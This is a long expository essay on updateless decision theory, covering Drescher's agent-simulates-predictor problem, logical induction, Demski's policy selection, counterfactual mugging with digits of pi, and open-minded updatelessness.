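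Wei Dai objected in the comments that this gives up too much. He cares more about what "rational" means than about making the recommendations easier to accept. He thinks we should rule out a more elegant theory, in which it is always right to do what is rational, before conceding that we ought to force our future selves to be irrational. Schmied replied that he offered his framing mainly as a way to talk to people who reject UDT, and that he does not want UDT's supporters to adopt it as their real view. He also suggested that rationality might have two facets, one concerning decisions and the other commitments. Dai still worried that winning people over this way would leave them with a confused concept later.

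Schmied has also disagreed with a reader who holds that CDT and FDT are both right because CDT identifies the rational act and FDT the rational decision procedure, much as act and rule utilitarians evaluate different things. Schmied responds that supporters of FDT and UDT make the stranger claim that the act these theories recommend is itself correct, and he believes they are right.

The case for committing to X does not depend on this dispute, because the agent can see that committing earns 7 and waiting earns 0 whether or not it would call the later act rational. What it calls the act may affect how firmly it keeps a commitment like the one in Bomb*, where breaking the commitment would save a life. The agent has no such temptation in the two-task example.

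Timing is a bigger problem for the great commitment. Schmied urges people to make it as soon as possible, since a commitment can't change a prediction somebody has already made. He thinks humans lose little by starting late because nobody has yet predicted them in enough detail for it to matter. But he also says they can work out later what the commitment covers. The partner in the two-task example can't wait for that, because it has to know whether to prepare for X or for Y. It couldn't learn this from an agent's promise to do whatever it would have been good to commit to.

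## How an agent loses by out-thinking its predictor

The agent in the two-task example needed to commit because its partner could not finish a long calculation in time. In April 2010 Gary Drescher described a problem, known as "agent simulates predictor", in which the agent can finish every calculation that matters and loses nearly a million dollars because it can. He distilled the problem from versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Wei Dai and others had already discussed.

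### Drescher's problem

The payoffs are those of Newcomb's problem, but the predictor is weaker than the agent. It can't run the agent's program in detail. It knows which decision theory the agent follows and roughly how much computing power the agent has, and it reasons from those two facts. The agent follows UDT and can simulate the predictor completely. It reasons as follows:

1. It simulates the predictor and learns whether the opaque box is full.
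2. It now gives that fact probability 1. Conditioning on its own choice leaves a probability of 1 unchanged, so the contents no longer seem to depend on what it does.
3. Whether the box is full or empty, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one.
4. It takes both boxes.

The predictor can foresee this without simulating anything. The last three steps lead to the same action whatever the agent learns in the first, so the predictor concludes that the agent will take both boxes and leaves the opaque one empty. The agent's simulation correctly shows an empty box, and the agent gets $1,000. It would have received $1,000,000 if it had followed a different theory from which the predictor could deduce that it would take only the opaque box.

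UDT was supposed to prevent this kind of loss. It stops an agent from choosing a new policy based on what it observes, but this agent learned the forecast by calculation, without observing anything. The agent compares policies using its current probabilities, and if those already include the result of the simulation, it evaluates every policy against the same box contents. Computing the forecast is therefore as harmful as looking inside the box. A logically omniscient agent would do no better, since its prior would contain the forecast from the start.

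Computing the forecast and then ignoring it helps only if the agent committed to ignoring it beforehand and the predictor can tell. An agent that decides whether to ignore the forecast only after computing it already knows what is in the box, and it has the same reason to take both boxes, the extra $1,000.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) gives a formal version with two axiom systems, PA and ZFC. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is strong enough to prove that PA's theorems are true. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the action in the first proof it finds. The predictor fills the box if it finds a proof that the agent will take only that box.

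Suppose first that the agent uses ZFC, with a limit on the length of its proofs, and the predictor uses PA without a limit. ZFC proves that the agent takes one box exactly when PA proves that it does. The agent can therefore prove that taking one box yields $1,000,000. It can't prove that any action yields more, so it takes one box. The predictor can confirm this in PA by following the agent's calculation to the end, so it fills the box.

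The agent loses if it and the predictor exchange axioms and limits. The agent can now search through all the proofs in PA, which is enough to follow the predictor's calculation to the end. If the box is full, PA proves that taking both yields $1,001,000, so the agent takes both. If the box is empty, PA proves that taking both yields $1,000 and doesn't prove that any action yields more, so the agent again takes both. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes both in either case, so the predictor leaves the box empty.

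In this second case the agent has more computing time than the predictor but weaker axioms. It can compute the forecast, but it can't prove that the forecast reliably predicts its own choice. A commenter on the post grants that taking both boxes is defensible here, since the agent can't even prove from its axioms that the predictor's axioms are consistent, but still finds it worrying that the agent proves that taking one box yields nothing and never proves that it yields $1,000,000.

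The same thing can happen in bargaining. In *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a human and a UDT agent each write a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives that many dollars, and otherwise neither receives anything. The agent predicts the human perfectly, and the human knows this. Whatever number m the human writes, the agent's best reply is 10 − m. Writing 10 would be risky, because the agent would get nothing whatever it wrote and would have no reason to reply with 0. So the human writes 9 and the agent settles for 1. A fixed 9 would get the same reply, but the human chose 9 by reasoning about how the agent would reply, much as Drescher's predictor does.

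### Logical time

Logical time orders decisions by how much computation has gone into them rather than by when they happen. Suppose a chess player imagines moving a bishop, sees that this would lose, and moves a pawn instead. The imagined game comes earlier in logical time than the real move, because the real move depends on how the imagined game went.

In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor acts first by the clock but second in logical time, because it works out the agent's choice before filling the box. Before choosing, Drescher's agent works out what the predictor did, so it comes second in both orders. Knowing what others will do is usually an advantage, but here it means that the forecast can no longer depend on the agent's choice, except through the predictor's general knowledge of how such agents behave.

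A quick choice helps the agent because the predictor can reproduce it. Suppose the predictor can carry out 1,000 steps of computation. If the agent chooses in 100 steps, the predictor can repeat those steps and learn the choice, but it can't do this if the agent takes a million steps, including a full simulation of the predictor. It then has to base its prediction on what agents of this kind generally do. Agents that use everything they learn take both boxes, so it predicts that this one will too.

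The agent can carry out the 100 steps years after the predictor has filled the box, because anyone who knows the program can work out the result in advance. Unlike the commitment in the two-task example, this kind needs no contract or announcement. But it does need a predictor that knows the agent's program and can tell that the agent will act on the early result whatever it computes later.

In a comment on Chris Leong's *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* (2018), Jessica Taylor (jessicata) says that an agent that is updateless about logic will commit to a policy early in logical time when that raises its expected utility, so that even predictors with little computing power will know the policy. Leong's post points out that real predictors would understand some algorithms better than others, though theorists often model an imperfect predictor as one that is right some fixed percentage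 of the time. A predictor might be right 99% of the time about simple agents and do no better than chance with complicated ones. An agent can raise such a predictor's accuracy by making its own choice simpler to work out.

### Logical induction

An agent that chooses early has to compare policies before it has finished calculating their consequences. It therefore needs reasonable probabilities for mathematical claims it has not yet proved or refuted. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computable way to get them.

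Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. On day n, the reasoner will buy or sell shares at a list of prices, written Pₙ. A price of 30 cents means the reasoner gives the sentence a probability of 30%. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly adds sentences to a list of proved results.

Each trader is a rule that turns each day's prices into orders to buy and sell. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to compute its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit.

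Suppose the market always priced the sentence "the nth digit of pi is a 7" at 20 cents for large n. A trader could sell one such share every day. If about one digit in ten is a 7, the trader would collect 20 cents per share and pay out 10 cents on average, so its profits would grow forever. A logical inductor can't be exploited this way, so its price must approach 10 cents, unless some efficient method predicts the digits better. The price of a single sentence also can't keep swinging between, say, 30 and 60 cents, because a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high, so every price settles towards a limit.

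The definition relaxes an older standard, which required that nobody could ever offer the reasoner a set of bets that guarantees it a loss. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that a bookmaker can do this just by knowing one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't, so only a logically omniscient reasoner could meet that standard. They prove that, for any theorem prover, there is a computer program that meets the new one.

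Logical inductors learn many patterns long before they can prove the individual cases. If a program only returns numbers in a certain range, the inductor's prices come to reflect this without anyone running the program on each input. Similarly, an inductor can learn how agents of a certain kind behave from simpler cases. It also learns to trust its future prices more than its present ones.

These guarantees apply in the limit as n goes to infinity. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the known bounds on learning speed are poor, that the method wastes computing resources, and that it is not a decision procedure.

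### Policy selection

The obvious way to make decisions with a logical inductor is to run it to day n and take the action with the highest expected utility under Pₙ. This fails in Drescher's problem because Pₙ already reflects the forecast. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* treats such failures as a sign of instability. In its example, an agent knows it will take a reward of 10 over a reward of 5 whatever an unfinished calculation shows. But before it learns the result, it might want to commit to taking the 5. Such an agent would prefer to run on a different decision theory.

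Abram Demski, one of the authors of *Understanding Trust*, proposed a way round this in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). The agent makes one choice early, about how to use what it will learn later. Let f(n) be a stage much earlier than n. The agent then does the following:

1. It runs the logical inductor to stage f(n).
2. It considers a set of programs, each of which takes a list of market prices as input and returns an action. For each program π, it uses the early prices to estimate E(U | the agent selects π).
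3. It selects the program with the highest estimate.
4. It runs the inductor on to stage n, gives the prices Pₙ to the selected program, and takes the action that the program returns.

One of the programs might be "take the action with the highest expected utility by Pₙ", which leaves the decision to the agent's later and better-informed beliefs. Another might be "take only the opaque box", which ignores Pₙ. A third, for a game with another player, might cooperate only if Pₙ makes it likely that the other player will cooperate. The agent's early choice of program can thus let its later reasoning influence the action as much or as little as seems useful.

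The agent needs data for its early estimates, so it occasionally selects a program at random. These choices can't be predicted from the early prices, but a party that runs the inductor further can predict them. Unlike with ordinary exploration, a predictor that gets past stage f(n) can foresee the experiments and fill the box for them, so the agent can learn what taking one box is worth.

The set of programs also has to grow with n, so that it eventually includes the best one, but it must not grow too quickly. When an agent picks the highest of many rough estimates, it tends to pick one that is too high. A trader in the early market can profit by betting that the top-scoring programs will do worse than their estimates, and its bets help correct the error. This works only while the set is small enough for an efficient trader to search.

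### Where the million comes from

In Demski's version of Drescher's problem, the agent and the predictor both use logical inductors, and the agent runs its inductor longer. This removes the difference in axioms, since an inductor that runs for long enough learns to trust the results of stronger proof systems. Suppose f(n) is the square root of n and the agent runs its inductor to stage 10,000, so it selects a program at stage 100. Suppose also that the predictor runs its inductor to stage 1,000.

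At stage 100 the agent can't yet tell what the predictor will forecast. But in simpler cases of the same kind, the forecasts have nearly always matched the agents' choices, and the early prices reflect this. If those prices give the forecast a 99% chance of being right, the program that takes only the opaque box has an estimated value of $990,000. The program that acts on the later prices would take both boxes, so its estimated value is $11,000. The agent therefore selects the program that takes one box.

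The predictor passes stage 100 on its way to stage 1,000, so it can work out which program the agent selected. That program is very simple and always takes one box. The predictor can see this, so it fills the opaque box.

The agent goes on to stage 10,000 and computes that the box is full. By its latest beliefs, taking both boxes would earn $1,000 more. It runs the selected program anyway, takes one box and receives $1,000,000. It gets the million because the predictor can reproduce the computation that fixed its choice, and its later thinking can't change that choice. In the earlier accounting, the agent gives up $1,000 in strategy quality and gains $1,000,000 because the predictor knows its policy.

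The agent need not distrust its later beliefs to do this. It can expect them to be more accurate than its present ones, as logical inductors do, and still not want its later self to act on them in this case.

The best program depends on exactly how the predictor fills the box. If it does so whenever it gives the agent at least a 95% chance of taking one box, the agent can select a program that takes both boxes slightly less than 5% of the time. This adds just under $50 to its average winnings. If the predictor instead puts in $1,000,000 multiplied by the probability q that the agent takes one box, the average payoff is

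1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − q)

which is highest when q is 1, so the agent should always take one box.

Demski applies the method to several other problems. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent occasionally tries the $10, learns its value and starts taking it regularly. In a version of counterfactual mugging where Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin, the agent pays as long as the digit is too hard to compute by stage f(n), because the early prices still give both outcomes a substantial chance.

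In another case, a creator builds an agent to plant flowers, and runs its program only if the creator can predict that the agent will plant them. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. It will plant them if it selects its program before learning that it exists, but once it knows, it has no reason to. If the inductor starts with information that reveals the agent's existence, such as sensory data, the method fails because no stage of the inductor is early enough.

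Policy selection also resists a form of blackmail in which a perfect predictor sends a letter demanding money. The predictor sends the letter if either a rare disaster is about to happen or the agent would pay on receiving it, but not both. Suppose the disaster has a 1% chance of happening and costs $1,000,000, and the letter demands $1,000. An agent whose policy is to refuse gets the letter only when disaster is coming, and loses $10,000 on average. An agent whose policy is to pay gets the letter only in the other 99% of cases and pays each time, so it loses $10,990 on average. The agent selects the policy of refusing because it loses less money and leaves the risk of disaster unchanged.

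These results suggest a different way to handle the dispute over logical counterfactuals. Someone outside a decision problem can treat it as a function, inserting different agents and seeing what happens. An agent inside the problem that knows its own choice can't do this. Demski proposes going back to a stage at which the agent doesn't yet know its choice, and comparing programs by ordinary conditional probability. This comparison doesn't require defining what would happen if a computation had a different output. But each early stage gives a somewhat different version of the problem, and Demski sees nothing that marks one as correct.

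### Choosing the stage

The method works in Drescher's problem only if f(n) falls in the right range. With the predictor still at stage 1,000, the possibilities are roughly these:

| Stage at which the agent selects | What the early prices reflect | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Almost nothing | An arbitrary choice |
| 100 | Forecasts match choices, but this forecast is still unknown | One box and $1,000,000 |
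| 5,000 | The forecast itself | Both boxes and $1,000 |

Demski has no principle for finding this range. The agent should select its program after its beliefs have become sensible but before it learns anything it would do better not to act on. Logical induction provides no way to tell when either happens. He therefore called policy selection "just a dirty trick which doesn't provide any insight", though he thought it solved more problems than any other such trick.

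A more slowly growing f covers more cases, because the agent selects its program using beliefs from before it could compute easier facts, but it also makes the agent learn more slowly. If f(n) is the square root of n, the agent selects with the beliefs of stage 100 when n reaches 10,000. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, n has to reach 2^100, or about 10^30, before the agent selects with beliefs that good. Until then it chooses with cruder probabilities and takes wilder possibilities seriously. An agent that pays Omega even when the digit of pi is easy to compute has to accept this slower learning.

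Bad early beliefs would do little harm if the agent could recognise them as bad. It could then select the program that defers to later prices except where the agent has good reason to think that others are predicting it. But logical induction guarantees almost nothing about early prices, including whether they accurately reflect their own unreliability. An agent could be badly wrong about a predictor and just as wrong about how much to trust that belief.

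In a comment on Demski's post, Richard Ngo suggested adding another layer. The agent would use its beliefs at stage f(f(n)) to decide how to use those at stage f(n), and then use those to decide how to use its beliefs at stage n. If f is the square root and n is 10,000, the agent would start with its beliefs at stage 10. This gives the agent more protection against learning too much, but it also relies on even cruder beliefs. Someone still has to choose f. A rule that always left out exactly the harmful information would have to identify it first, and an agent that did this itself would already have learned what it was trying to avoid.

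Demski replied that it seemed better in principle to respect human intuitions about which facts an agent should refuse to act on. An agent that refuses to act on too many facts may give control to beings that nobody believes exist, while one that acts on too many may miss chances to cooperate. These intuitions are a reasonable guide in particular cases, but relying on them substitutes judgment for the missing principle.

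### Problems that no choice of stage solves

Policy selection fails on Troll Bridge for any f that keeps growing. In Demski's version, the troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses as a random experiment. An agent that starts out afraid of the bridge will cross only in experiments, so every crossing ends in an explosion and its fear seems justified.

An agent with sensible initial beliefs eventually goes wrong too, by much the same Löb's theorem argument as in the earlier version. If it had a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, it would cross only in experiments, and the troll would blow up the bridge. It can therefore prove that crossing leads to an explosion, so it stops crossing. With a slower f, the agent only finds this argument later. Demski credited the main ideas to a colleague and said he had not checked the proof sketch in detail but was fairly sure of the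 conclusion.

Demski thought that, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents using policy selection might adopt a rule he calls NicerBot, which cooperates slightly more often than it expects the other player to. If two such agents each start by expecting cooperation half the time and add five percentage points at every step, their expectations rise to 55%, then 60%, and eventually to certainty. This outcome isn't stable, because a player facing NicerBot does better by cooperating slightly less than NicerBot does. Without proving either claim, Demski guessed that play might stay close to mutual cooperation anyway, and he expected the results to change dramatically if the two agents used different functions f.

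Demski's later *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) describes the general difficulty in terms of equilibria, combinations of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. Games with cooperative equilibria usually allow almost any other outcome as an equilibrium too, including some in which nobody gets what they want. Selecting a program early doesn't ensure that the agents end up in a good equilibrium.

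Policy selection also commits the agent to the program it selects. The agent can keep thinking about the world, but it can reconsider its choice of program only if the program allows that. Demski expected some result about consistency over time to hold, because a program that wanted to replace itself with an equally fast one could look up what the later prices imply the other would do, and do the same. He found this unsatisfying because it doesn't explain how an agent could keep improving its policy while remaining true to its earlier choices. A comment on Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) similarly points out that Drescher's problem calls for a decision procedure that deliberately leaves out certain information, but the problem has no later steps in which that procedure could benefit from becoming more powerful.

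### Demski's later doubts

By 2019 Demski doubted UDT itself as well as his way of approximating it. Thinking for longer changes an agent's probabilities, so it is a kind of updating, and UDT tells agents to choose before they update. Yet agents seem to need this kind of learning to deal with one another, because they form expectations about other players from how similar games have gone. Demski still thought it made sense to be updateless about empirical facts, such as how a coin landed, but no longer about logical facts. He was uneasy about treating the two differently, because he suspected they can't be cleanly separated.

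In 2024, *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* could not cite a theorem showing that UDT agents would keep their own decision theory if they were able to change it. Demski and colleagues proved one in 2025, but it doesn't settle Drescher's problem, because it assumes an ideal agent that doesn't have to choose between thinking early and thinking late.

The unsigned *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to replace logical omniscience with a single condition on the agent's inductor. It also allows a gap in one of the theorem's other assumptions, if the average gap shrinks to zero over many rounds of learning. The gap in any particular round can still be large, so the theorem would give little assurance to an agent that meets Drescher's predictor once, after a limited amount of thought.

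In an undated research statement for the research mentoring programme MATS, *Abram Demski*, Demski says he has given lower priority to combining UDT with learning and now uses logical induction to study agents that do update. He models the progress of human science and philosophy as one inductor and the progress of AI as another, and asks when the first should trust the second.

In *Coherent Care* (2026), Demski still argues that people who see no appeal in UDT are missing something, but he also identifies a drawback. He treats a decision problem as a test of how well any decision procedure does, and he asks that the agent's probabilities match what actually happens in the test. For every problem of this kind, UDT defines a procedure with the highest expected utility, but it doesn't define one procedure that is best for all of them, because the best procedure depends on a prior that the problem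 doesn't supply. CDT and EDT avoid this drawback by working from the agent's current beliefs.

Demski writes that one of the main philosophical questions for supporters of UDT is what a real agent's prior is, including which mathematical truths it should already include. In Drescher's problem, the choice of prior changes the agent's payoff by $999,000. The agent takes both boxes if its prior includes the forecast, but takes only one if its prior leaves out the forecast and includes the fact that such forecasts are usually right.

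## Letting a later, better-informed self revise the plan

An agent that chooses its policy early has to decide how much of the policy to commit to. If it commits to every response, it can't correct an early mistake, but if it commits to none, its later self will act on whatever it learns, which is how Drescher's agent lost nearly a million dollars. The hardest cases arise when the later self learns a mathematical fact, because that fact was already true when the agent chose its policy.

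### Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi

Suppose Omega replaces its coin with the millionth decimal digit of pi. An even digit counts as tails, so Omega asks the agent for $100. An odd digit counts as heads, so Omega pays $10,000 to an agent that would have paid the $100. The agent can't compute the digit yet, so it gives each parity a probability of one half. By the time Omega arrives, the agent has a faster computer and uses it to find that the digit is even.

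*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives an argument that the agent should still pay:

1. Imagine that the agent, before it can compute the digit, has to write a program P that will face Omega in its place. P will be able to compute the digit. The agent receives whatever P wins or loses.
2. The only thing about P that matters is whether it pays when asked.
3. Making P pay is therefore the same as accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.
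4. The agent gives each parity a probability of one half, so the bet is worth $4,950 and the agent makes P pay.

If an agent should always do what it would have wanted to bind itself to do, it should behave like P and pay even when the digit's parity has become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. In effect, it would still care about a world it knows to be mathematically impossible.

Wei Dai's original puzzle was about bargaining. An agent that wants only paperclips learns that the digit is odd and that it controls a universe with room for 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. If the digit had been even, an agent that wants only staples would have controlled a universe with room for 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples. Before either knew the digit, both would have agreed to swap control, since each would then expect ½ × 10^20 of what it wants instead of ½ × 10^10. Dai asks whether the paperclip agent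 should now hand over its universe. He thinks two people who are building an AI together and disagree about its goals face the same question. They can fix the weight of each person's goals now, or let the AI settle the weights later, when it knows more than they do.

An agent that pays Omega can still use mathematics in other decisions. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, an account of a 2013 meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contrasts the mugging with a straight bet in which the agent wins $100 for naming the digit's parity correctly and loses $100 for a wrong answer. Guessing wins nothing on average, while computing the digit wins $100. The agent should therefore compute the digit for the bet but pay Omega as if it had never computed it.

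It is much less clear how far back the agent should go. Demski raises the problem for a mugging that depends on whether some large number is prime. Suppose the number is about 10^100, and Omega asks for $100 if it is composite and pays $10,000 if it is prime. Paying is the better policy if the number has more than about a 1% chance of being prime. Roughly one number in 230 of that size is prime, so an agent that considers only the size should refuse. If the agent also knows that the number is odd, the chance rises to one in 115, and it should still refuse. If it also knows that the number is not divisible by 3, the chance is one in 77, and it should pay. The best policy therefore depends on how much arithmetic the early self has done, and UDT does not specify how much it should have done.

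*Two Types of Updatelessness* calls problems like this "mixed-upside". The gain goes to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes in, so whether there is a gain depends on the prior. The post suggests that agents could handle a different group of problems, "all-upside" ones, more objectively.

### The world where the digit is even

When the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what the agent would have done had it been even. With a coin this is easy, because Omega can run a copy of the agent and tell it that the coin landed tails. Telling a copy that the digit is even would work only if the agent took Omega's word for it, and this agent checks. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* objects that the copy would compute the digit, find that it is odd, and realise that something was wrong.

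Nesov suggested that Omega could find the step in the copy's program that computes the parity and replace its result with "even". A reader asked what Omega would do if the question were whether 0 is odd. So much of a program's reasoning relies on such facts that there is no single step to replace, and the answer would depend on how Omega rewrote the rest.

Another commenter proposed that Omega compare proof lengths. If the digit is odd, "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent doesn't pay" are both true, because their shared condition is false. Omega could go by whichever has the shorter proof. A proof that goes through the agent's code would normally be shorter than one that computes a million digits. But if the digit turned out to have a very short proof, both statements would too, and the agent might have no way to make the proof that it pays the shorter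 one, so it would lose the prize. One reply was that the mugging may only make sense when the digit is harder to settle than simple facts about the agent.

*Doubts about Updatelessness* argues that the impossible world cannot be cleanly defined for an agent that uses logical induction. Some of the agent's simulated traders compute pi by well-known methods, some use encrypted calculations, and some check their own work for errors. To make them all report the wrong digit, Omega would have to falsify the mathematics connected with that digit, then whatever is connected with that mathematics, and eventually all of mathematics. If Omega alters only the calculations it recognises, one agent may earn the prize and another nothing because they do arithmetic differently. The problem would then violate policy fairness, which requires that payoffs not depend on the details of how an agent thinks.

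The post also describes how an agent that already knows the digit when it chooses its policy can exploit this weakness. It can decide to pay only if its calculation gives the wrong digit, which would suggest that it is inside Omega's hypothetical. This policy costs it almost nothing, and it still collects the prize if the digit is odd. The post concludes that these problems are more about controlling the predictor's computation than about caring for impossible worlds. This account is plausible for an agent that knows the digit from the start, but it helps less with one that must choose its policy before learning the digit.

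*Operationalizing FDT* suggests that an agent might literally return to an earlier state, from before it knew the fact. The agent then doesn't need to define a world with different mathematics, though it does need an earlier state whose judgments are worth following.

### What the predictor holds fixed

An updateless agent need not ignore everything it learns after its starting point. *Doubts about Updatelessness* describes an agent that may look at a clue before a mugging. The clue is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a second bit matches it 75% of the time. Omega asks for $1 if the second bit is 0. If it is 1, Omega pays $2, provided the agent would have paid on 0. Always paying is worth

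½ × $2 − ½ × $1 = $0.50

Paying only if the clue is 1 is worth

½ × (¾ × $2 − ¼ × $1) = $0.625

so the agent does better if it looks. This assumes that Omega leaves the clue unchanged when it imagines the second bit coming out differently. If Omega always imagines a clue of 0 along with a second bit of 0, an agent that pays only on a clue of 1 never wins the $2 and sometimes loses $1. The agent should then choose its policy before it sees the clue. The best policy is to pay only on a clue of 0, which wins the $2 whenever the second bit is 1 and is worth ½ × $2 − ⅜ × $1 = $0.625.

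Demski and colleagues make the same point with a biased coin whose bias the agent doesn't know. Omega shows the agent several practice tosses, then makes the real one. It asks for $10 on heads and may pay $100 on tails. In one version, Omega considers only what the agent would have done after the practice tosses it actually saw. The agent should then estimate the bias from those tosses and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. In the other version, the chance of receiving the $100 depends on what the agent would have done after every possible series of practice tosses. The agent should then always pay, because the coin is fair on average.

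A short formula shows why UDT gives both answers. Let φ be the statement that the agent responds in a certain way to an observation o₁. Then

E(U | φ) = Σ P(o | φ) · E(U | φ, o)

where the sum runs over everything the agent might observe. If φ makes no difference to the probabilities of the observations, or to the expected utility after any observation other than o₁, only one term in the sum changes. The agent maximises that term, which is exactly what an agent that updated on o₁ would do. UDT recommends something else only when the response affects what happens in other branches.

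Demski and his co-authors hope to extend this result to things an agent learns by calculating. They call the prior of an agent with limited computing power "terrible", because the early beliefs of a logical inductor can be almost anything. Such a prior would do much less damage to an agent that reacted to its later calculations whenever this did no harm elsewhere. But the formula requires a list of possible observations, and it isn't obvious what belongs on that list when the agent learns by calculating.

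### Handing control to a stronger program

Scott Garrabrant, in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017), explains why being updateless is easy with observations but hard with logic. In the usual models, the agent is logically omniscient and learns only from observations, so it is as capable at the beginning as it will ever be. It can choose a table of responses that it fully understands, and its later selves can follow it without thinking.

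An agent that learns logic as it goes becomes more capable over time. Its first self can't hold a table that covers every mathematical fact it might later discover, so it has to choose a complicated program to run instead. The program will be more powerful than the self that chose it, and that self won't understand it. Garrabrant compares this to a person who designs an AI more capable than themselves and wants it to keep doing what they want. He calls both situations "robust delegation". For the agent's selves never to conflict, a single set of aims has to govern them all. Those aims must be simple enough for the earliest self to understand, and the latest self must use all its power to pursue them.

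Demski and colleagues run into a similar obstacle. They replace the observation in a policy with the agent's complete list of beliefs, so a policy assigns a response to each belief state the agent might reach. But a sentence that lists all the prices in a logical inductor's market is much longer than any sentence the market has priced, so the agent has no probability for the belief states its policy depends on. Sam Eisenstat's modification adds rules for assigning probabilities to these long sentences. This solves the problem of size, but the agent also needs sensible beliefs about what would follow from each of its possible responses.

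The workshop notes describe an attempt to formalize what the weak early self did not know. The participants wanted a "logical prior" that gave weight to mathematical theories that might be inconsistent, as long as the agent's creators hadn't yet noticed a contradiction. They first tried building random theories one axiom at a time, rejecting only those with short proofs of a contradiction. This process could get stuck, because adding either an axiom or its negation might allow a short proof of a contradiction.

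A later attempt seemed to work. The agent begins with theories such as "PA, and the digit is even" and "PA, and the digit is odd", and gives weight to both even though one is inconsistent. It samples random proofs from each theory, with a probability that depends on their length, and uses them to estimate the utility of running each possible program. It then runs the program with the highest estimate. Because the agent selects a program rather than an answer, the program can compute the digit for a straight bet and still pay Omega. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* later used the early prices of a logical inductor for a similar purpose. Both methods need a good starting point, which the notes on the first method describe only as "a suitable prior".

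### The trade-off between learning and strategy

Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on logical updatelessness, thinks the difficulty would remain whichever method the agent used. An agent that acts on a newly learned fact can make better choices, but it can no longer cooperate with the selves it would have been had the fact been different, and it may become easier for others to manipulate. Soto concludes that an agent has to trade the benefits of using what it learns against the benefits of ignoring it.

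The conflict disappears if the agent knows what is coming. Suppose it expects the digit of pi to matter only when Omega visits and when a television quiz asks for the digit's parity. It can adopt the policy of paying Omega and giving the quiz host the computed answer, and it loses nothing in either case. Real agents rarely know which situations they will face or which facts will matter in them, so they have to adopt a general rule about what to react to. Any such rule will be wrong in some situations they did not foresee.

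Soto argues against learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use, because that decision can itself depend on the facts. Suppose the agent learns that the digit is even and then considers whether to ignore it. It sees that ignoring the digit will cost $100 and gain nothing, so it decides not to, and Omega can foresee this. If the agent's decision doesn't depend on the digit, the agent has decided without using what it learned, as an updateless agent does. Adding a second rule to decide when the first applies only raises the same problem for the second rule.

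Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the idea that updateless agents are afraid of information. He wrote that such an agent reacts to what it learns as its past self would have wanted, so it should never need to stay ignorant. Soto agreed that an updateless agent may choose to learn, based on its prior, and called his own talk of fear a caricature. But before learning anything, the agent must still use its prior to judge which facts its policy should depend on. Agents with different priors will judge differently, and Soto sees no rule that gives the right answer for all of them.

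Another commenter argued that updateless agents should do at least as well as agents that update, because they can adopt the policy of updating whenever it looks best and, in the worst case, do what their ignorant self would have done. This is true if "best" means best by the prior, but an agent with a bad prior may reject updating when it should have adopted it. Soto accepts that a good prior helps by allowing for its own errors, but he doubts that it could allow for enough of them in a world with many other complicated agents.

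A third proposal, close to Demski's view in 2019, is for the agent to act on everything it works out and stay updateless only about what it observes. The agent would then have no reason to avoid thinking clearly, and it would still pay Omega after an ordinary coin toss. But it would refuse to pay when the mugging uses a digit of pi, a loss the commenter was willing to accept. Soto doubts that this distinction is sharp, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine's argument that logical and empirical knowledge can't be cleanly separated. Another commenter replied that the two differ in at least one way, since unlimited computing power would remove all uncertainty about pi but not about how a coin landed.

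Soto also worries that some agents won't respect the line and will gain at the expense of those that do. The commenter had suggested that an agent could use an ordinary precommitment in the few cases where it needed one. Soto pointed out that the agent would have to make that precommitment before it had thought much about anything, so the precommitment might be bad.

### Open-minded updatelessness

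So far the agent has been uncertain about possibilities it could name. An agent may also discover a possibility it had never thought of, like the job applicant whose plan doesn't cover an offer of work abroad. Its prior gave this possibility no probability, so the agent can't use the usual rule to update on it.

*Open-minded updatelessness* compares two ways an updateless agent can respond when it discovers something it hadn't considered. A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its plan, though this may be impossible, for instance if it has just learned of a rule that forbids its next move. An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have started with if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now. It then follows the best policy under that revised prior among those consistent with its past actions.

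The post illustrates the difference with Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or dare to drive on. Alice plays against a predictor who moves first but foresees how she will respond. He dares if he expects her to swerve in response, and swerves if he expects her to dare regardless. For illustration, say Alice gets 10 if only the predictor swerves, 0 if only she swerves, and −90 if they crash. As far as she knows, all predictors behave this way, so she plans to dare whatever happens and expects to get 10.

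Then she sees the predictor dare. It now occurs to her that there might be "crazy" predictors who always dare, whatever they foresee. (They needn't be irrational. They might have committed themselves to a standard of fairness that Alice has never heard of.) Her two possible plans look like this if she thinks she should have given crazy predictors a probability of 0.2:

| Alice's plan | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor | Expected utility |
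|---|---|---|---|
| Dare whatever happens | 10 | −90 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10 |
| Swerve if the predictor dares | 0 | 0 | 0 |

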